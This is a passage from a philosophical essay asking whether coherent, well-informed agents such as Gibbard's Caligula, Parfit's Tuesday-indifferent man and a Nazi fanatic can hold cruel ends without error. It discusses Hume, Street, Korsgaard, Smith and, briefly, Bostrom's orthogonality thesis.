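Appeals to prudence cannot move Karl, because he wants his ideal more than he wants to live. Long before Hare, David Hume denied that such a preference is contrary to reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he claimed that a man can, without going against reason, prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or prefer what he admits is the lesser good for himself.

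Hume thought that only something that represents the world can contradict reason, because a contradiction is a disagreement between an idea and the object it copies. Anger is not a copy of anything, any more than thirst or height is. Hume allowed that we call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not work, but he held that the fault then lies in the person's judgement, not the passion. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't.

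The camp doctor Klein may have held a false belief of this kind when he called the Jews a gangrenous appendix. Karl does not rely on any false belief, and killing David's family is an effective way to get what he wants, so Hume could not call him unreasonable.

Hume's argument depends on his claim that passions represent nothing. Some philosophers reject this claim because they think that to want something is to see it as good, and that a person can be wrong about what is good. Later writers argue for Hume's conclusion in another way. They describe a person with a cruel or pointless aim in enough detail to rule out every ordinary mistake, and then ask what mistake remains.

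### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard, who named Hare's conditional reflection principle, described such a person in a 1999 article. He imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who had a reputation for sadism. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer. Real sadists are often muddled, and may tell themselves that their victims deserve it or feel ashamed afterward. Gibbard's Caligula has no such illusions or regrets, and he would still endorse torture however long he thought about it.

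We can add that Caligula imagines his victims' pain perfectly, and that he enjoys it more the better he imagines it. Hare thought that fully knowing someone's preference produces a matching preference in the knower, so he would have to say that this Caligula does not really know what his victims want.

Gibbard grants that Caligula is coherent but denies that he has a reason to torture anyone. He can do this because, like Hare, he does not think normative judgements state facts. When Gibbard says Caligula has no reason to torture, he expresses his own acceptance of norms that forbid it, and these norms apply to Caligula whatever norms Caligula himself accepts. Gibbard can therefore disagree with Caligula without first finding him inconsistent.

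Sharon Street goes further in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), arguing that such "ideally coherent eccentrics" are possible and are not mistaken. She calls the theory behind this Humean constructivism. As Hopster explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017), the theory is that a person's judgement about what she has reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from all her other judgements about reasons, together with the non-normative facts.

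A person can still be wrong about her reasons. In Hopster's example, Laura thinks she has a reason to order bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered, and would change her order if she did. Or she may know this and disapprove of eating endangered species, but fail to connect the two thoughts when she orders. Either way, she is wrong by her own standards, and her friends may see it before she does. Caligula has no further fact to learn or thought to connect, so Street has to say that his judgement about his reasons is correct.

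Many readers find this hard to accept. Hopster quotes Michael Bratman, who thinks our ordinary thinking about reasons supports Gibbard's denial. According to a reader's comment on exapologist's blog (2013), Street tries to make her conclusion easier to accept by separating moral reasons from reasons overall. On that view, we can say Caligula acts monstrously without saying that he has misjudged what he has most reason to do.

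Hopster adds that other people may have excellent reasons to stop Caligula. He also doubts that ordinary thinking is as absolute as Street's critics suppose, and cites a 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues. When both parties to a moral disagreement belonged to the subjects' own culture, the subjects tended to say that at least one must be mistaken. They said so less often when one party came from a very different culture or from outer space.

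This may help Street with aliens, but not much with Karl, who lives next door to David and belongs to a culture like ours. We also cannot learn from a survey what mistake Karl makes, if any. Hopster also suggests that we should not regard the most bizarre coherent agents as moral agents. We could use the term that way, but doing so would not show Caligula that he had made a mistake.

### Pain on a future Tuesday

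Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose strange preferences harm only himself. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather face great suffering next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, even though he minds the pain as anyone would when Tuesday comes. He has no strange belief about Tuesdays, and Parfit says that his indifference is simply a fact about him. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, although he has the facts right and plans well.

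Street replied that the man looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell sets out Street's two interpretations in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

In one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday, to avoid a headache on Wednesday, and on Tuesday morning he tries desperately to cancel it. This resembles a quarrel between two people who share a body. We may object that on Monday he is harming someone who does not consent, which is different from objecting that he is irrational.

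In the other interpretation, the man, whom Street calls Indy, still doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes. He feels it but remains calm, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday because he would stop minding pain. So it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays, when they will not make him suffer.

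Chappell objects that Indy's experience of pain changes from day to day, so he may simply prefer to have pain when it bothers him least, and not care about Tuesdays themselves. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that controls everything he experiences. In the first, he suffers intensely on a Tuesday, but the operators make him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. In the second, he suffers moderately on a Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

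Chappell is right that Street's sympathetic interpretations change Parfit's case. But his conclusion that the man who chooses intense suffering is irrational rests on intuition, as he says himself. He has not found two of the man's attitudes that contradict each other. The example alone therefore cannot settle whether rationality requires more than coherence and information. Anyone who thinks it doesn't will say that the man, however odd, makes no mistake, while anyone who is certain that he does make one will conclude that rationality requires something more.

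### The argument behind the examples

The arguments about Caligula, the man with the Tuesdays and the fanatic all have the same form:

1. Name a set of constraints, such as having coherent aims and no false beliefs.
2. Describe an agent who meets all of them and has a certain final end.
3. Conclude that the constraints do not rule out that end.

Mathematicians similarly show that a statement does not follow from some axioms by describing a structure in which the axioms are true and the statement is false. The description of a coherent Caligula or a true fanatic has to be consistent, but no such person needs to have existed. Opponents of these arguments therefore mostly attack step 2 or propose a further constraint.

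If the constraints concern only how a person's attitudes fit together, there is a general way to carry out step 2. Suppose a nurse wants to relieve suffering, and we can represent her preferences by giving each outcome a number *u*, which is higher the less people suffer. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. When outcomes are uncertain, she chooses the action with the highest expected value of *u*.

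Now suppose Caligula values every outcome at −*u*. He prefers C to B and B to A, so he prefers C to A. He chooses the action with the highest expected value of −*u*, and he may know as much medicine as the nurse. He breaks none of these rules of coherence, although his ranking is the reverse of hers. A rule that excludes him but not her must mention suffering or something else about the content of their aims.

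This method has some limits. An aim may defeat itself, as when somebody wants never to pursue any aim. Each argument also applies only to the constraints specified in it, so proving that coherence permits cruelty does not prove that reason permits it, unless reason is nothing more than coherence.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a claim of this kind about artificial agents. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so Parfit's man may be highly intelligent even if Parfit is right to call him irrational. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the narrower claim that very intelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The possibility of such agents does not show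 how likely they are, and Bostrom notes that his thesis does not make it easy in practice to give an agent a chosen goal.

### The stricter test that the fanatic passes

Caligula and Parfit's man only have to be coherent and well informed. Karl, as a fanatic, must also state his end without naming any individual and prescribe it for every role. The other agents would often fail this stricter test if they turned their aims into moral claims.

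| Agent | Aim | Could he turn it into a moral claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume's man | To save his own finger from a scratch, even if the world ends | Only if he also wants the world to end rather than have anyone else's finger scratched |
| Caligula | To make everyone except himself suffer | Only if he also wants others to make him suffer |
| Parfit's man | To avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays | Only if he can say what makes a day a Tuesday without naming a particular day or calendar |
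| Karl | That people of a certain ancestry die | Yes, if he can describe the ancestry without names |

Caligula presumably does not want anyone to torture him, so he cannot consistently say that people ought to torture each other. But like an amoralist, he does not have to say that, so not wanting to be tortured does not make him incoherent.

Karl, like Caligula, is coherent and informed, but he also meets the requirement of universalizability. If Karl is possible, his example shows, as Caligula's does not, that all three constraints together fail to exclude his cruel end. Someone who hoped to stop Caligula by requiring him to accept the same treatment from others would still have to deal with a Caligula who welcomed it.

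But Caligula is a better example than Karl of people who make no moral judgements, because Karl's example does not directly concern them. Caligula also shows that an agent's ends can be coherent even if they refer to one particular person, whereas Karl's moral principle cannot refer to a particular person.

### Are some ends irrational in themselves?

Parfit's imagined man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he prefers great agony on a Tuesday to slight pain on another day. Parfit thought that the man has no reason for this preference, since the day of the week makes no difference to how much the pain hurts, but he did not claim that the man contradicts himself. In *On What Matters* (2011), he developed this into a general theory that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want, not from our wanting them. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, Parfit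 thought we can see that each of us has a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we now care about it, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2.

If Parfit is right, rationality requires people to respond to such reasons, and Caligula and Parfit's man fail to do so, however coherent they are. Parfit can therefore accept the descriptions of these agents and still reject the arguments about them. He chose his example well, because few people dispute that their own agony would be bad, even though deep disagreements in ethics may seem to count against self-evident truths.

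It is harder to use this theory against Karl. Parfit also believed that we can have reasons to prevent other people's agony, but he did not think these reasons are always conclusive. Karl may admit that David's fear and pain are reasons to spare him but insist that his own ideal outweighs them. Parfit then has to claim that a person's ancestry is no reason at all to want him dead. Most people will agree, and Parfit could say that Karl is wrong even if no proof will convince him, like someone who cannot see that 1 + 1 = 2.

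Hare could not have given this answer, because he denied that there are normative facts for Karl to miss. Parfit gives up Hare's aim of arguing from what Karl already accepts.

In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), a response to Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025), Clarke-Doane points out that conclusions about what is good or rational, unlike scientific ones, ideally lead to action. Williamson emphasizes this too. A realist like Parfit therefore has to explain how a truth about reasons is connected to what a person does. Suppose Karl admits that "irrational" correctly describes his end, as "mammal" correctly describes a whale. He can still ask why he should avoid being irrational. Parfit would say that nobody who really understood the word could ask this. Hare had said something similar about "ought", and he concluded from it that such words do more than state facts.

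### What Korsgaard thinks every agent must value

Christine Korsgaard tried to derive a moral end from agency itself, so that no one could reject it by disagreeing about what is valuable. In her Cambridge lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she starts from the fact that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They need a reason to decide, and they find one in some description under which they value themselves, which she calls a practical identity. Stanford University's course notes *Reflective deliberation* give the example of a teacher. If he never turns up to his lectures, he can't think of himself as a teacher, so being one gives him a reason to go.

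Karl may think of himself as a Nazi, and this identity apparently gives him a reason to kill. But Korsgaard argues that, because he is human, he needs some practical identity to have a reason to do anything. If he treats any identity as a source of reasons, he must therefore value his own humanity, by which she means his capacity to reflect and choose. She then argues that reasons are essentially public, as the meanings of words are, so he must also value other people's humanity, which would require him to give up being a Nazi.

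G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could be committed to his code of strength and honour in the same way that a decent person is committed to morality. Korsgaard agreed that the Mafioso's identity gives him real obligations, but replied that he has a deeper obligation to give up that identity, and that he would discover this if he kept asking why it mattered to him.

Gibbard invented his coherent Caligula in an article about these lectures, to show that a person may go on asking such questions without discovering anything of the kind. Caligula may need the capacity to choose in order to value anything, but he also needs air, and he does not have to treat air as the source of everything's value. Even if he values his capacity to choose, he may think it gives reasons only to him. When a prisoner begs him to stop, he understands the words and knows that the prisoner has a reason to want him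 to. Korsgaard has to show that he cannot understand this reason without acknowledging it as a reason for him too. The comparison with language does not seem to be enough, since people can agree on what a plea means and disagree about whether to grant it.

It is also uncertain how strictly an identity binds someone who has it. Korsgaard admitted that a person can act against his identity once without losing it, as a teacher can miss one lecture. A man who values humanity might likewise make an exception for David and still see himself as someone who values it. Korsgaard could say that he would be acting against his own values, but this is a weaker charge than saying that he could not act at all.

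If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, however, it would accomplish more than Hare's. Karl can escape Hare's argument by giving up moral judgements, but he cannot escape Korsgaard's by giving up action, since even deciding to do nothing is an action. David Enoch replied in 2006 that being unable to stop acting does not make the rules of agency authoritative. A man who cannot leave a game may still not care about winning it, and Karl may not care whether his behaviour counts as "action" in Korsgaard's sense.

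### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would want the same things for the same circumstances. He agreed with Hume that desires and beliefs are different states, but thought people can reason about their final ends by making their desires more coherent and unified. For example, someone who helps his friends and dislikes seeing strangers hurt may come to want everyone's welfare for its own sake, because this general desire explains and supports his particular ones.

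Many people change their minds this way, but the result depends on the desires they begin with. Caligula's desires are already unified, since he wants everything else for the sake of other people's suffering. A new concern for his victims would make his desires less unified. Karl's desires are more mixed, because he likes David and wants to live himself. He could make them more unified by giving up either his ideal or his liking for David.

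Smith supported his view with the history of morals, in which argument has helped people agree about slavery and other matters that once divided them. This agreement is evidence that moral argument works on many people. But most of them already had sympathies their opponents could appeal to, so it shows little about someone who has none. Smith accepted that the convergence might fail, and thought that there would then be no normative reasons as we ordinarily conceive of them.

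In a 2013 article, Smith tried to show that every ideal agent would share some desires. An ideal agent is very good at learning about the world and at satisfying her desires. To use these abilities over time, she has to rely on her later self not to sabotage them, for example by believing whatever is most pleasant. Smith argued that she must therefore want not to interfere with her own use of them. He thought it would be arbitrary to care about her later self in this way and not about other people, so he concluded that she must also want not to interfere with other people's use of their abilities.

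If this is right, Karl is not an ideal agent, because killing David interferes with everything David might do. But a person can rely on her later self to be careful without wanting carefulness as a final end. Karl can also resist the extension to other people for the same reason he resisted Hare's comparison between morality and prudence, which is that he will live through his own future and not David's.
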